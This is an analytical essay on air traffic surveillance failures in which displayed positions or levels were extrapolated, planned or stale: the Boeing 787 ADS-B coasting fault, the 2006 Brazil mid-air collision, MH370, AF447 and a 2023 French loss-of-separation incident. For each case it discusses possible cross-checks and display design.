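Canada stopped using ADS-B to separate about 71 aircraft, which Runway Girl Network calls a blacklisting of the 787. Australia kept using ADS-B for them because it judged that losing surveillance of these aircraft, and the automatic alerts that depend on it, was the greater risk. According to FlightGlobal, Airservices Australia told ICAO that it might still restrict 787s to below 29,000 feet, depending on how quickly airlines installed Boeing's fix.

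The argument for withdrawing surveillance separation from all 787s is that controllers need positions they can trust, and nothing in a 787's messages showed which positions were extrapolated. Restricting only the seven aircraft known to be affected would have left others with the same software unrestricted. The argument against withdrawal is that it removes surveillance separation from every 787 flight because of a rare fault.

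A simple comparison shows what the choice depends on. Let f be the share of flying time in which the broadcast position is false. Let R₁ be the extra collision risk per hour when it is false, and R₂ the extra risk per hour when controllers must handle the aircraft without surveillance separation. Withdrawal is safer if

f × R₁ > R₂.

If the position were false for one hour in 10,000, withdrawal would be safer only if a false hour were more than 10,000 times as dangerous as an hour of procedural separation. That favours Australia's approach where R₂ is substantial, for instance where controllers rarely practise procedural separation or must make room for it in busy airspace. R₂ was probably much smaller at Gander, where controllers routinely use procedural separation over the ocean, so both countries could have been right. However, neither could measure f well, because they knew only of the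 cases that someone had noticed.

Australia's argument about alerts also has a weakness. A route alert could reveal the fault, but a conflict alert calculated from a false position could fail when it was needed. For example, the software might not warn controllers about two aircraft 2 miles apart if the display showed them 10 miles apart. A compromise would have been to keep the 787s on the display, with their alerts, but give them procedural separation. Controllers could then still have noticed a deviation without relying on the displayed position to keep aircraft apart.

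Boeing told FlightGlobal that the fault was "not a safety concern" because systems such as radar supplied the positions controllers needed. This holds only within radar coverage, which much of Australia's interior lacked. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), a rule proposed that February, however, warned of potential mid-air collisions. It also said that, under certain conditions, 787s could send old pressure altitudes in their replies to secondary radar. Radar could still measure such an aircraft's horizontal position, but it would show the controller the wrong height. Other aircraft's collision-avoidance equipment uses the same altitude replies.

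The United States had more radar to fall back on and chose to remove the suspect data. The FAA's *Change to Automatic Dependent Surveillance Broadcast Services* (2017) announced a filter that withholds an aircraft's ADS-B reports from controllers if the aircraft has sent erroneous positions or has a known fault that could produce them. Controllers use secondary radar for these aircraft instead. The filter does not protect other pilots, because their ADS-B receivers still pick up the broadcasts directly.

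### Why the usual checks passed

A ground system normally measures data age from the time of a report, not from when the aircraft took the measurement. Reports from the 787s kept arriving, so this age stayed near zero while the last accepted GPS position became minutes old.

The tracker's uncertainty estimate did not reveal the error either, because each extrapolated report reduced it just as a genuine report would. A predictor that started from this track would have produced a narrow forecast around a false position.

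The quality indicators failed because they describe only the navigation source, which was working, and don't account for errors introduced between that source and the transponder. The position error at Gander was about 70 kilometres, or about 190 times the containment radius for the minimum NIC of 7.

Quality indicators can also understate the quality of the data. The FAA's *Recent ADS-B Avionics Issues Observed in the United States* (2020) describes 787s with a mixture of receiver models that wrongly broadcast a NACv of zero, so US controllers' systems ignored their ADS-B data. ICAO's *ADS-B GNSS Performance Issues in Australia* reports that the equipment on some Airbus A350s set NACp to zero even when it treated the position as valid. Such faults deprive the controller of usable data, but the reason for the loss is at least visible.

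Two proposed additions to ADS-B would not have solved the 787 problem. Both were discussed in February 2026 at a joint meeting of RTCA, the US standards body for aviation electronics, and its European counterpart (RTCA, 2026). One would broadcast the status of radio interference with satellite navigation, but the 787s' receivers were not experiencing interference. The other would authenticate messages, which could help against spoofing by outsiders, but the 787s' false reports came from the genuine transmitters.

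### How much extrapolation the standards allow

Like the US rule, EASA's *CS ACNS.D.ADSB.110 Horizontal position and velocity data refresh rate* and the requirements published with it let equipment extrapolate over the short delay before transmission. They limit this delay to 1.5 seconds within the aircraft's ADS-B system. If the equipment overcompensates, the broadcast position may be up to 0.2 seconds ahead of the aircraft, or about 50 metres at 480 knots.

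These limits cover normal delays. When input is lost, the general rule is that an airliner's transponder marks a value invalid once updates have been missing for 2 seconds or twice the value's maximum update interval, whichever is longer. Under such a rule, an aircraft that truly lost its GPS input would broadcast altitude without position after a few seconds.

Valid data kept reaching the 787s' transponder function, but in a form that it did not process. If the time limit depended on whether packets arrived, and not on whether the software accepted a position from them, it would never have expired. This is an inference, but it fits an earlier post, *Boeing 787 position flaw*, in which Ladkin (2015) passed on an assessment from a contact at EUROCONTROL. The contact's view was that the equipment standard ED-102A specified how to coast when input was missing but was "not very specific on erroneous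 data". Ladkin suspected a gap in the requirements.

According to the same contact, the format in which ADS-B ground stations forward reports to control centres also did not explicitly mention coasting by the aircraft. The format does have a field for a failed independent position check, so a ground station that can make such a check can pass on the result even if the aircraft has given no warning.

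Later equipment may extrapolate for longer. RTCA's *Seventieth Meeting SC-186* (2018) lists an extended time limit for extrapolating satellite positions among the planned changes for DO-260C, the next version of the US standard. EUROCAE's *MOPS for 1090 MHz Extended Squitter ADS-B and TIS-B* (2021) is the technically identical European edition of DO-260C. A longer limit helps maintain a track through brief interruptions, but at 480 knots each additional second adds about 250 metres of unmeasured flight. Designers of predictors should therefore not assume that every position was measured within the last 2 seconds.

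### Checks that could have exposed the false positions

Route adherence alerts, a form of conformance monitoring, were well suited to the Gander event, in which the display showed an aircraft leaving its route while it was still on it. But they cannot detect a position error along the route, and they do not show whether the aircraft or the data are wrong. A controller who trusted the display might tell the crew to turn back towards the route, sending a correctly flown aircraft off it. The controller should first ask the crew for their position and compare it with another source.

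Over the ocean, that source could be Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Contract (ADS-C), in which aircraft send position reports to a control centre, usually by satellite link. These reports come from the flight management system and do not pass through the transponder's extrapolation software, so they would have shown errors both sideways and along the route. Aircraft commonly send them only every 10 to 15 minutes, though a controller can request one sooner. The reports also rely on the same satellite navigation as ADS-B, so agreement between the two would not rule out a faulty GPS position.

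Signal arrival times provide a more independent test, because they depend on where the transmitter really is. Take two receivers, and suppose that the broadcast position is wrong by a distance e along the line between them. The expected difference in arrival time is then wrong by up to

Δt = 2e / c,

where c is the speed of light. An error of 1 nautical mile produces a discrepancy of up to 12 microseconds, which is easy to measure with clocks that agree to within 1 microsecond. With only two receivers, some errors leave the time difference unchanged, so the check works better with three or more. It does not work at all where only one station receives the aircraft, as can happen in remote areas.

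Receivers on satellites can extend this kind of check to such places. Aireon's *Independent Estimation of Aircraft Positions* (2025) describes RefTrack, a system that estimates aircraft positions without relying on the positions that aircraft report. Aireon, which collects ADS-B signals from space, developed RefTrack to fill gaps and find areas of satellite-navigation interference. Comparing its estimates with reported positions could also reveal a 787 that was extrapolating, if the estimates were accurate enough to detect errors of the size that mattered.

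According to the ICAO account, the aircraft's geometric height did not update while the transponder function was extrapolating. In a climb or descent, the fixed geometric height would disagree with the changing pressure altitude within seconds, which could reveal the extrapolation without additional receivers.

In level flight the evidence takes longer to appear. An airliner in cruise holds a constant pressure altitude, but surfaces of equal pressure slope where there is wind. At speed V with a steady crosswind U, the geometric height changes at a rate of approximately

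dh/dt = f U V / g,

where f here is the Coriolis parameter, which represents the effect of the Earth's rotation, and g is gravitational acceleration. At middle latitudes f is about 10⁻⁴ per second. At 480 knots, a crosswind of 30 metres per second changes the height by about 4.5 metres a minute, or one 25-foot reporting step every 1.7 minutes. A height that stayed fixed for 10 minutes would then be suspicious. With a crosswind of 5 metres per second, the same step would take about 10 minutes, and the test would have to rely on the small random variations normal in satellite heights.

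*Future Monitoring ADS-B* describes a related comparison that the FAA already makes, using ADS-B data to measure altimeter errors between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, with at least 180 consecutive observations for each track. This suggests that the data can support a check of geometric height, although a live alarm would have to work faster and give fewer false warnings. The check would also fail if the aircraft froze its pressure altitude at the same time, which the FAA's 2018 proposal suggests could happen under some conditions.

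A tracker could also look for reports that match its predictions too well. Let r be the difference between the reported and predicted positions, and S the covariance matrix that the filter expects for it. The quantity

d² = rᵀS⁻¹r

should average 2 for a two-dimensional position if the filter's assumptions are correct. Over 30 independent reports, the sum should average 60 and fall below about 32 only once in a thousand times. Extrapolated positions follow a nearly perfect straight line, so their sum could be far lower. But successive GPS errors are not independent, and an autopilot in smooth air also flies very steadily. A low sum would therefore justify a comparison with another source, not the immediate removal of a track.

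Of these checks, signal arrival times best combine speed and independence where enough receivers pick up the aircraft's signal. Elsewhere, route alerts and geometric height can indicate that a position may be wrong, and an ADS-C report can help determine whether it is. A system that uses any of these checks should record when the position last passed an independent check, separately from when the last message arrived.

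### How Boeing and the regulators corrected the fault

The first correction was new software for the aircraft's surveillance system, made by Rockwell Collins. Ladkin reports that in April 2015 its release was expected in August, and that design review and laboratory tests had indicated it fixed the problem. The software also moved the aircraft to ADS-B version 2, which US rules would require from 2020.

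In June 2016, however, the FAA saw a 787 with version 2 extrapolate its track during the last turns before landing at Los Angeles, where a straight-line position quickly becomes inaccurate. At 180 knots, an aircraft that has turned 90 degrees moves away from its straight-line position at 4.2 nautical miles a minute. The error reaches 3 nautical miles, the smaller separation minimum, in about 42 seconds.

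Boeing issued another service bulletin in June 2017. The final version of the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), published in November, required the new software within 12 months on aircraft with the listed faulty versions. The FAA estimated that 115 of the 136 aircraft on the US register needed it, at a labour cost of $340 each. Boeing pointed out that some aircraft might still carry other software versions. The FAA agreed that three of these versions could also send incorrect data, but left them for a later rule to avoid delaying the correction.

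In September 2020, nine months after the deadline, the FAA's filter list still included 32 Boeing 787s, and 18 of them had flown within US ADS-B coverage that year. Some may already have had the correction, because an aircraft stayed on the list until its national regulator told the FAA that the work was complete.

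## Planned values shown in place of measured ones: Brazil 2006 and flight MH370

The 787s broadcast calculated positions instead of measured ones. Ground systems can similarly substitute values from a flight plan. In Brazil in 2006, about an hour before a mid-air collision, a controller's screen showed a planned level in the field for the authorised level. In 2014, Malaysia Airlines gave the planned position of flight MH370 to controllers, who passed it on as a report from the aircraft.

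### Two level fields on the Brazilian label

On 29 September 2006, an Embraer Legacy business jet flying from Brasília towards Manaus collided with Gol flight 1907, a Boeing 737 flying the opposite way on the same airway. The collision happened at 19:56:54 UTC at flight level 370 (about 37,000 feet). All 154 people on the 737 died. The Legacy lost part of a winglet, but its crew landed it at a military airfield and all seven people aboard survived.

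The Legacy's flight plan had three cruising levels: 370 as far as Brasília, 360 from there to a waypoint called TERES, and 380 after that. The clearance the pilots received before departure gave only 370, and they understood it to apply all the way to Manaus. No controller later told them to change level.

CENIPA's *Final Report* (2008), by the Brazilian air accident investigation centre, explains the label that controllers saw beside each aircraft. It contained two level numbers with a symbol between them:

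- The left number was the level at which the aircraft was flying. It normally came from the transponder. If the transponder's altitude stopped arriving, the system substituted a height from an air-defence radar that also measures elevation, known as a 3D radar.
- The symbol gave the source of the left number. An equals sign meant the transponder, and a Z meant the 3D radar.
- The right number was the cleared level, the one that a controller had authorised. Controllers changed it from the keyboard when they issued a new clearance.

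About two minutes before a waypoint where the flight plan contained a change of level, the software changed the right-hand number from the cleared level to the planned one. This was meant to remind the controller to consider the change and instruct the pilots, but the display did not indicate that the software, rather than a controller, had entered the new number.

A label reading 370=360 could therefore mean either that a controller had cleared the aircraft to descend and it had not yet started, or that nobody had cleared it to descend.

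The controller's electronic flight strip summarized the flight for each part of the route. It had separate fields for the cleared and requested levels, but the software initially copied the requested level into both. So the strip for the leg after Brasília showed 360 in both fields before any controller had cleared the Legacy to that level.

### How controllers came to place the Legacy at level 360

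The table follows the label from the last radio contact.

| Time (UTC) | Left number | Symbol | Right number | Origin of the right number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:51 | 370 | = | 370 | Clearance |
| About 18:53 | 370 | = | 360 | Flight plan |
| 19:02 | Varies between 360 and 385 | Z | 360 | Flight plan |
| 19:24 | 3D radar height | Z | 360 | Entry by a controller who believed it |

At 18:51 the Legacy's pilots called the controller of sector 7, reported level 370 and learned that they were under radar surveillance. They were still about 52 nautical miles south of Brasília, in neighbouring sector 5, whose controller had handed them over early. The planned level change was also in sector 5. In *U.S. Detailed Comments on Draft Final Report of Aircraft Accident*, investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board judged it likely that the sector 7 controller thought a colleague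 had already cleared the Legacy to descend. Controllers can give such a clearance in advance, for example by telling a crew to maintain 370 until Brasília and then descend to 360.

The Legacy passed Brasília at 18:55, turned onto the new airway and stayed at 370. For seven more minutes the label showed 370 on the left and 360 on the right, and the controller did not call. The sector had only five other aircraft, so CENIPA found no sign that excessive workload was the reason.

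At 19:02 the transponder stopped transmitting, probably because one of the pilots had put it on standby by mistake. Five radars lost its signal at the same moment but kept receiving other aircraft nearby. A Z replaced the equals sign, and the circle around the Legacy's position symbol disappeared. Both changes showed that the transponder's data had gone, but the left number remained. AIN's *Brazil Cenipa report blames pilots, ATC in midair* (2008) describes how the imprecise radar height confused the controller about the aircraft's altitude.

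The 3D radar values ranged from 1,000 feet below the Legacy's true level to 1,500 feet above it. Aircraft at these levels normally need 1,000 feet of vertical separation, so this radar could not reliably show which of two adjacent levels an aircraft was using. Some of its values happened to be close to 360 and seemed to confirm a descent that the Legacy had not made.

The automatic change made this coincidence more dangerous because the inaccurate height on the left could now match the planned level on the right. If the right field had still shown the real clearance, 370, a radar height of 360 would have looked like a deviation and given the controller a reason to call.

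Another controller took over at about 19:15. According to CENIPA, the first controller had assumed the Legacy was at flight level 360 and passed this on. At 19:24 the second controller typed 360 into the cleared-level field. This entry is the best evidence of what the second controller believed, because the investigators could not interview the controllers.

The entry also changed the strips for the rest of the route, including the one at the Amazonic control centre, which was handling the Gol flight. To controllers there, the planned level now looked like a clearance that the aircraft was following. Without the entry, the strips beyond TERES would have shown 380. CENIPA suggests that the second controller might then have questioned the Legacy's crew more insistently about the need to climb.

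After the transponder loss, the control centre first called the Legacy at 19:26:51. The centre made seven calls in all, and the pilots made 19 of their own from 19:48, but nobody confirmed the aircraft's level. The pilots heard only the centre's last call, missed part of the frequency it gave, and got no answer when they asked for a repeat.

The controllers believed the Legacy was at flight level 360, 1,000 feet below the Gol flight at 370. The rules allowed a 1,000-foot gap only between aircraft with working transponders and required 2,000 feet otherwise, so the separation would have been too small even if the controllers had been right. Applying the rule for a lost transponder would have moved the aircraft apart without anyone having to discover the Legacy's true level.

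An automatic conflict detector that relied on the cleared levels of 37,000 and 36,000 feet would have repeated the mistake, calculating a 1,000-foot gap between two aircraft that were at the same height.

### How the Brazilian and US investigators weighed the causes

The NTSB sent its comments on 18 November 2008, and the Brazilian investigators appended them to their report. The US team did not substantially disagree with the facts, but it considered the display a much larger factor in the accident than they did.

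The NTSB's main criticism was that requested and cleared levels looked identical. It called the automatic change a poor design that allowed the automation to "lead" the clearance. The NTSB argued that typing in a level helps controllers check that they have issued it and that the pilot has read it back correctly. The automatic change removed that check. The NTSB recommended either ending the automatic change or using a colour or a blinking number to distinguish a requested level from a cleared one. It also recommended showing the 3D radar height only when a controller asked for it.

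The NTSB's *U.S. Summary Comments on the Draft Final Report of the Aircraft Accident* proposed that the probable cause was both aircraft following air traffic control clearances that put them on the same airway, at the same level, in opposite directions. It attributed this conflict to many individual and institutional failings in the control service. It listed the undetected loss of collision-avoidance equipment and poor communication with the Legacy as contributing factors.

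CENIPA instead described the automatic change as a defence, because it created a visible mismatch that should have prompted the controller to act. Controllers learned about this feature in training and had always worked with it. CENIPA also put more weight on the Legacy's pilots, who were busy with a laptop when the transponder stopped and did not notice the standby indication for almost an hour. The investigators did not try to measure how much each factor contributed.

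The Brazilian view has some merit. If the software had left the cleared level at 370 and done nothing else, the label would have shown 370=370, and a controller who had forgotten the planned change would have seen no mismatch. The reminder was useful, but it did not need to look like a clearance. The US proposal would have kept the reminder and removed the ambiguity, with few drawbacks.

The appeal to training is weaker. CENIPA found that the controllers' manual gave two definitions of the cleared level and did not clearly explain that the field could hold a planned level. Training can teach controllers what an ambiguous number might mean, but they still need other information to know which meaning applies.

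The US conclusion that the automatic change led to the controller's misunderstanding is plausible but hard to prove without the controller's account. The controller may have relied on the strip, which also showed 360, or not looked at the label. Better marking of the cleared level might therefore not have been enough. The Z already marked the radar height correctly, and nobody acted on it. This supports the US recommendation to hide the unsuitable number until a controller asks for it.

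According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the NTSB objected that the Brazilian report acknowledged deficiencies in air traffic control but did not sufficiently analyse them or include them in its conclusions about the cause. The US comments do credit the Brazilian investigators with recommending that the loss of transponder altitude be made more obvious to controllers.

### MH370: a projected position that became a report

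On 8 March 2014, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 disappeared with 239 people aboard on its way from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing. It had just reached IGARI, the waypoint where responsibility for the flight passed from Kuala Lumpur's control centre to Ho Chi Minh City's. This timeline uses Malaysian local time (UTC+8) and follows the *Safety Investigation Report* (2018) by the Malaysian ICAO Annex 13 Safety Investigation Team for MH370.

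| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:19 | The crew acknowledge the instruction to contact Ho Chi Minh City |
| 01:21 | The aircraft's transponder-based symbol disappears from Kuala Lumpur's radar display |
| 01:39 | Ho Chi Minh City asks Kuala Lumpur where the aircraft is |
| 02:04 | Kuala Lumpur passes on the airline's information that it is in Cambodian airspace |
| 02:15 | The airline tells Kuala Lumpur's supervisor that it can exchange signals with the flight |
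| 02:34 | The airline gives coordinates east of Vietnam |
| 03:30 | The airline admits that the position was a projection |
| 05:30 | The supervisor activates the rescue coordination centre |
| 06:32 | The rescue centre sends a distress message |

The airline's information came from Flight Explorer, a flight-following system that calculated the aircraft's expected position from its flight plan and updated it every 30 minutes, rather than tracking the aircraft in real time. According to Malaysiakini's *MAS blames software for 'MH370 in Cambodia' gaffe* (2014), the airline explained that the program raised no alert when something was wrong and kept showing the predicted path until pilots advised otherwise. It would therefore have shown a missing aircraft moving along its route as if it were flying normally.

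The planned route did not cross Cambodia. The airline said that when staff zoomed in, the map showed the label "Cambodia" but not the one for Vietnam. This explains why they named the wrong country, but their larger mistake was to treat the projected position as evidence of where the aircraft was. The Star quotes the airline's later statement that the position was "not the actual aircraft position".

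The program had calculated an expected position, but people made stronger claims as they passed the information on. The airline's operations staff said that the aircraft was in Cambodian airspace, then that they could exchange signals with it, and later that it was still sending movement messages. At 02:37 Kuala Lumpur told Ho Chi Minh City that MH370 was still flying and sending position reports to the airline. The airline later told the public that "signals" had meant the expected location.

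The coordinates also came with a time, 02:33. This was the time of the calculated position, but it made the coordinates seem current. The last transponder-based radar position was already 72 minutes old. A position calculated from the flight plan would fit the planned route wherever the aircraft was, but the coordinates may have seemed more believable because they fitted that route better than Cambodia did.

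Controllers had some reason to doubt the airline's information. By 02:08 Ho Chi Minh City had reported that Phnom Penh had no information about the aircraft, and by 02:23 it had confirmed that the planned route stayed out of Cambodian airspace. The Malaysian investigators concluded that controllers should have assessed the airline's information more carefully, since the flight-following system was not part of air traffic control. They also found that the airline's staff lacked training in the system. The employee who had supplied the position said he had not noticed that the aircraft's movement on the screen was projected.

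Meanwhile, radar was detecting the real aircraft, which had turned back across Malaysia. A primary radar echo that appears to have been MH370 was on the display of the responsible Kuala Lumpur sector for a total of 12 minutes and 41 seconds between 01:30 and 01:45. The controller did not notice it. Unlike the projected symbol at the airline, the echo had no label identifying the flight. Malaysian military radar followed the aircraft to a point beyond the Strait of Malacca at 02:22, roughly 900 nautical miles from the coordinates that the airline gave about 12 minutes later.

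### How much the projection delayed the search alert

Kuala Lumpur's supervisor told investigators that he had been satisfied with the information that MH370 was still flying, and so took no further action. He went back to the rest area at around 02:30 and returned at about 05:30. The projection clearly contributed to the delay but was not its only cause.

The investigation team calculated that Kuala Lumpur should have declared the distress phase, the most serious of three alert stages, at 02:27. The distress message went out at 06:32, a delay of 4 hours and 5 minutes. The airline's admission and the activation of the rescue centre divide this into three parts:

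- From 02:27 to 03:30, or 63 minutes, the airline had not yet corrected the false position.
- From 03:30 to 05:30, or 120 minutes, the airline had corrected it but the supervisor had not activated the rescue centre.
- From 05:30 to 06:32, or 62 minutes, the rescue centre was active but had not sent the distress message.

Only the first part directly overlaps with the uncorrected error. The error may also have prolonged the second, because the airline gave its correction to a radar controller while the supervisor was resting. The supervisor had acted on the original claim, so the correction needed to reach him too. The third part had a different cause. The rescue coordinator told investigators he had too few details to act on.

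Other failures came before the airline's first message. Ho Chi Minh City should have reported the missing contact within five minutes of the expected time at IGARI, but it called 12 minutes after that limit. Staffing was also thin that night, and controllers without the required qualification were working at Kuala Lumpur's planning position. Afterwards, Kuala Lumpur did not tell Singapore, which was responsible for search and rescue in that airspace, that the aircraft was overdue.

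An earlier alert could have improved the search for the aircraft, whose location is still unknown, even if it might not have saved it. Under Kuala Lumpur's manual, controllers who believed an aircraft was lost were to inform civil and military radar units. Military radar lost the aircraft about a minute before Kuala Lumpur first passed on the Cambodian position at 02:04, then detected it again from 02:15 to 02:22. A prompt enquiry could have directed attention to the west while the measurements were still fresh.

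### Air France 447: a virtual flight over the Atlantic

Air France flight 447 disappeared on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009. *Sea Search Operations* (2012), by the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), places the loss more than 500 nautical miles from the nearest coast, in airspace without radar coverage. The BEA's *Note de synthèse* (2012) reports that the crew last communicated with the ground at 01:35 UTC and that the aircraft hit the sea at 02:14:28, before it was due to enter Dakar's airspace at 02:20.

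French investigators found that Dakar's control system had generated a virtual flight from the flight plan. It moved along the planned route through Dakar's airspace, and controllers mistook it for the real aircraft. By the time the virtual flight entered that airspace, the real one had been lost for more than five minutes.

Radio silence over the ocean was not alarming in itself, because conditions in the upper atmosphere often disrupt long-range radio. But this made the missing first contact with Dakar more important. Controllers could expect a call at the planned entry time and start looking for the aircraft if none came. A symbol that kept moving after that time made the flight appear normal when there was no evidence that it had arrived.

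### Planned, cleared, predicted and measured values

These cases involved values that can look alike on a screen but support different conclusions. A planned value comes from a flight plan and describes an intention. A cleared value records what a controller authorised. A predicted value is calculated from the plan or from earlier measurements. A measured value comes from a sensor reading of the actual aircraft.

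Planned, cleared and predicted values do not show what the aircraft is doing now. A pilot can depart from the plan, misunderstand a clearance or face an emergency that the prediction did not include. A measured value must also be accurate enough for its purpose, and the 3D radar heights in Brazil were not.

The fault in both cases was showing a planned value without its source or the age of the last measurement behind it. The table gives the source and the age.

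| Case and time | Value in use | Origin | Last usable evidence | Age of that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy, 19:24 UTC | Level 360 | Flight plan, then a controller's entry | Transponder altitude of 370 at 19:02 | 22 min |
| MH370, 02:33 local | Position east of Vietnam | Flight plan | Transponder-based radar position at 01:21 | 72 min |
| AF447, 02:20 UTC | Virtual flight entering Dakar's airspace | Flight plan | Radio contact at 01:35 | 45 min |

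In all three cases, the evidence was much older than the half-minute or so that a typical tracker coasts. A time limit on the tracker would not have prevented these errors, because the values came from flight-plan software that could continue without new measurements.

A value's origin also has to stay with it when the value passes between systems or people. The typed 360 in Brazil reached the next centre as an ordinary clearance. The MH370 projection was passed on by telephone, so a coloured symbol on the airline's screen would have helped only if the speaker had explained it.

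### When a projection is still useful

One could object that removing projections whenever measurements stop would make handovers and searches harder. The next centre has to know roughly when an aircraft will arrive. Rescuers need a place to start, and the last known position and planned route are often the best information available.

This is a good argument for keeping projections, but not for displaying them as observations. The estimate for IGARI was useful because it allowed Ho Chi Minh City's controllers to recognise that MH370 was overdue. An expected arrival is confirmed when the aircraft appears on radar or makes contact. If the software moves the symbol onward without that confirmation, the display no longer shows whether the aircraft arrived. A safer display would stop the symbol at the reporting point or mark the flight as overdue there, and keep the later estimates in a separate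 list.

In a search, a single projected point is also too precise. An aircraft with speed v that has been out of contact for time t can be anywhere within a distance of

r = v × t

of its last measured position, if it has enough fuel and wind is ignored. At 480 knots, an aircraft could have travelled up to 576 nautical miles in the 72 minutes before the time attached to the airline's coordinates for MH370. The planned route may be the most likely place to look inside that circle, especially after a sudden accident. But rescuers also need the last measured position and its time, so that they can consider a turn or diversion.

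While controllers are still managing a flight, a symbol that moves along its planned path can serve as a reminder, like the US coast tracks that follow a stored flight plan or the moving flight-plan label in the French 4-FLIGHT system. The symbol should look different from a measured track and show how long ago the last measurement arrived. Conflict-detection software can still use the planned path to identify aircraft that might be affected, but should not treat a 1,000-foot gap between a measured level and a planned one as proof that two aircraft are safely apart.

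## A loss warning deleted by two controllers: France, July 2023

In Brazil, controllers mistook a planned level on their screens for the aircraft's actual level. On 21 July 2023, controllers' screens in France correctly showed that an aircraft's surveillance data had stopped, but two controllers deleted the warning without checking it. The aircraft was an Albastar Boeing 737 with 191 people aboard. About 21 minutes after its transponder failed, it passed 2.6 nautical miles from another airliner at the same level.

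### From transponder failure to loss of separation

BEA's *Serious incident to the Boeing 737-809 registered EC-NGC operated by Albastar* (2025) reconstructs the flight from radar data, radio recordings and videos of the controllers' screens. The 737 was flying from London Stansted to Tarbes-Lourdes at flight level 350, through a sector of France's western control centre that covered only levels 345 to 365. Two controllers worked side by side. The tactical controller spoke to the pilots, and the planner checked incoming traffic for conflicts.

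At about 08:19 UTC, the tactical controller agreed to let an Airbus A320 behind the 737 fly at the same level. To keep the two apart, he sent the 737 straight to BALAN, a reporting point about 220 nautical miles to the south, near the boundary with the south-western centre. He also told the 737 to stay above Mach 0.77 and the A320 to stay below Mach 0.76.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:27:04 | Start of 4 minutes 15 seconds with no radio or telephone messages and no mouse movement at either position |
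| 08:30:35 | The 737's transponder stops transmitting |
| 08:30:58 | A marker at the last known position replaces the track |
| 08:33:48 | The tactical controller deletes the marker; the planner deletes his less than a minute later |
| 08:41:02 | The window listing the 737 as a flight without a track closes automatically |
| 08:48:18 | The 737 passes BALAN and its crew do not call |
| 08:48:38 | A military controller tells the south-western centre about the aircraft |
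| 08:50:27 | The distance to the other airliner falls below the 5-mile minimum |
| 08:51:28 | The distance reaches its lowest value, 2.6 nautical miles |
| 08:55 | Radar contact returns |

The other airliner was an Embraer 190 of the French airline HOP!, flying from Paris to Bilbao with 98 people aboard. The two aircraft crossed paths near Limoges, although AeroInside's headline places the incident near Paris. The Embraer's crew saw the 737 cross ahead of them and told their controller that it had not appeared on their collision-avoidance display.

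The 737 took a little over 17 minutes to cover the last 130 nautical miles to BALAN, so its ground speed was about 450 knots. At that speed it flew more than 150 nautical miles between the failure and the closest approach.

### What the screens showed

The western centre used ERATO, an electronic display that had replaced paper flight strips in 2015. It removed the track 23 seconds after the failure, within the usual coasting time. By then it had displayed several other warnings. The last column of the table combines the investigators' findings with inferences from the timing.

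| Time | Warning | Intended meaning | Likely reason it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:30:47 | "VERT" on the label | The aircraft has left its predicted vertical path; also appears just before a track disappears | Brief, and suggests a change of level rather than a lost signal |
| 08:30:48 | A crossed-out symbol on the label and a "V" in the list of aircraft on the frequency | Data from the transponder have stopped | Small, static and brief |
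| 08:30:53 | A circle around the track | The track is ageing | On screen for only 5 seconds |
| 08:30:58 | An aeroplane-shaped marker | Last known position of an aircraft that radar no longer reports | Identical to markers for irrelevant aircraft |
| 08:30:58 | A "Flights without track" window | An active flight plan has no matching track | Too common in this centre to suggest an emergency |
| 08:30:59 | An "F" replaces the "V" | Some prediction tools no longer work for this flight | A single letter in a list that neither controller checked |

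The first three warnings appeared and ended during the quiet period. The tactical controller next used his mouse at about 08:31:20, roughly 20 seconds after the marker replaced the track. From then on, only the marker, the window and the "F" could have alerted him.

The controllers could have been watching the screen without moving the mouse, but both said that the light workload may have reduced their vigilance and that they had been talking. The tactical controller, who had slept for about five hours at most, thought he might have been drowsy. The centre did not record sound at the workstations, so BEA could not establish more. Another static warning, about a failed data-link transfer, had been on both screens for more than four minutes from 08:22:40 without a response from either controller.

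A 2014 experiment by Imbert, Hodgetts and colleagues, which BEA summarises, suggests a better design for such brief warnings. It compared five ways of alerting people during an air traffic control task. Participants sometimes missed orange-red words on an aircraft's label, even when the words blinked. They noticed all three animated designs quickly and without error, but two of these disrupted the main task. One darkened the rest of the screen, and the other drew circles closing in on the aircraft. The third design, which placed four moving yellow chevrons around the label, offered the best compromise.

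Animation would have helped less with the marker. Both controllers saw it well enough to click on it, but neither considered what it meant.

### Why both controllers deleted the marker

ERATO created a marker whenever a track it classified as important stopped updating. Many of these tracks were unrelated to the controllers' own traffic. The tactical controller said common causes included aircraft near aerodromes, transatlantic flights, military flights and aircraft outside the sector. He said controllers generally deleted such markers out of habit, and that he had deleted two or three that morning.

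A rough estimate shows how rarely a marker would indicate a real transponder failure. The average operating time between failures for this transponder model was somewhere between 5,000 and 30,000 flight hours. With six aircraft on the frequency, a sector accumulates six flight hours every hour. If all six had equally reliable transponders, the time between failures in the sector would be between

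5,000 / 6 ≈ 830 hours and 30,000 / 6 = 5,000 hours.

The tactical controller had worked for about three hours that morning, so he had deleted roughly one marker an hour. At that rate, he would see between 800 and 5,000 irrelevant markers for each real failure. An instruction to treat every marker as a possible emergency conflicts with almost all of his experience on the job.

The system had the information to distinguish the two cases. The "Flights without track" window listed only flights with an active flight plan, and a symbol beside each flight showed whether it also had a marker. But the marker looked the same in both cases, so the controller had to read the window to tell them apart. At about 08:33:19, the tactical controller moved the window, which listed only the 737, to the edge of his screen. He deleted the marker 29 seconds later.

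Deleting a marker took one right-click, with no confirmation. Each controller's pointer was on the marker for less than a second. The confirmation click that EUROCONTROL gives as a way to meet REQ-1 has the same weakness.

The two screens were independent, so the planner still had his marker after the tactical controller deleted the one on the other screen. The planner could have acted as a second check, but he had the same habit of dismissing these markers, and the two did not discuss the warning. A second person adds little protection if both dismiss the same kind of warning for the same reason.

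Other clues remained after the deletions. The A320 had a speed limit only because the 737 was ahead of it. When the tactical controller removed the highlighting from that limit at about 08:38, he could have asked himself where the 737 was, but he had already forgotten it. The 737 also stayed in the frequency list, with its "F", until 08:51:07.

The "Flights without track" window closed at 08:41:02 because, according to the flight plan, the 737 should have left the sector, although no sensor had confirmed this. A similar window appeared in the south-western centre a few minutes later, this time without a marker. The tactical controller there moved it aside at 08:44:20, and the planner assumed that the flight was running later than the flight plan estimated. Neither called the western centre.

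### Training, reminders and earlier losses

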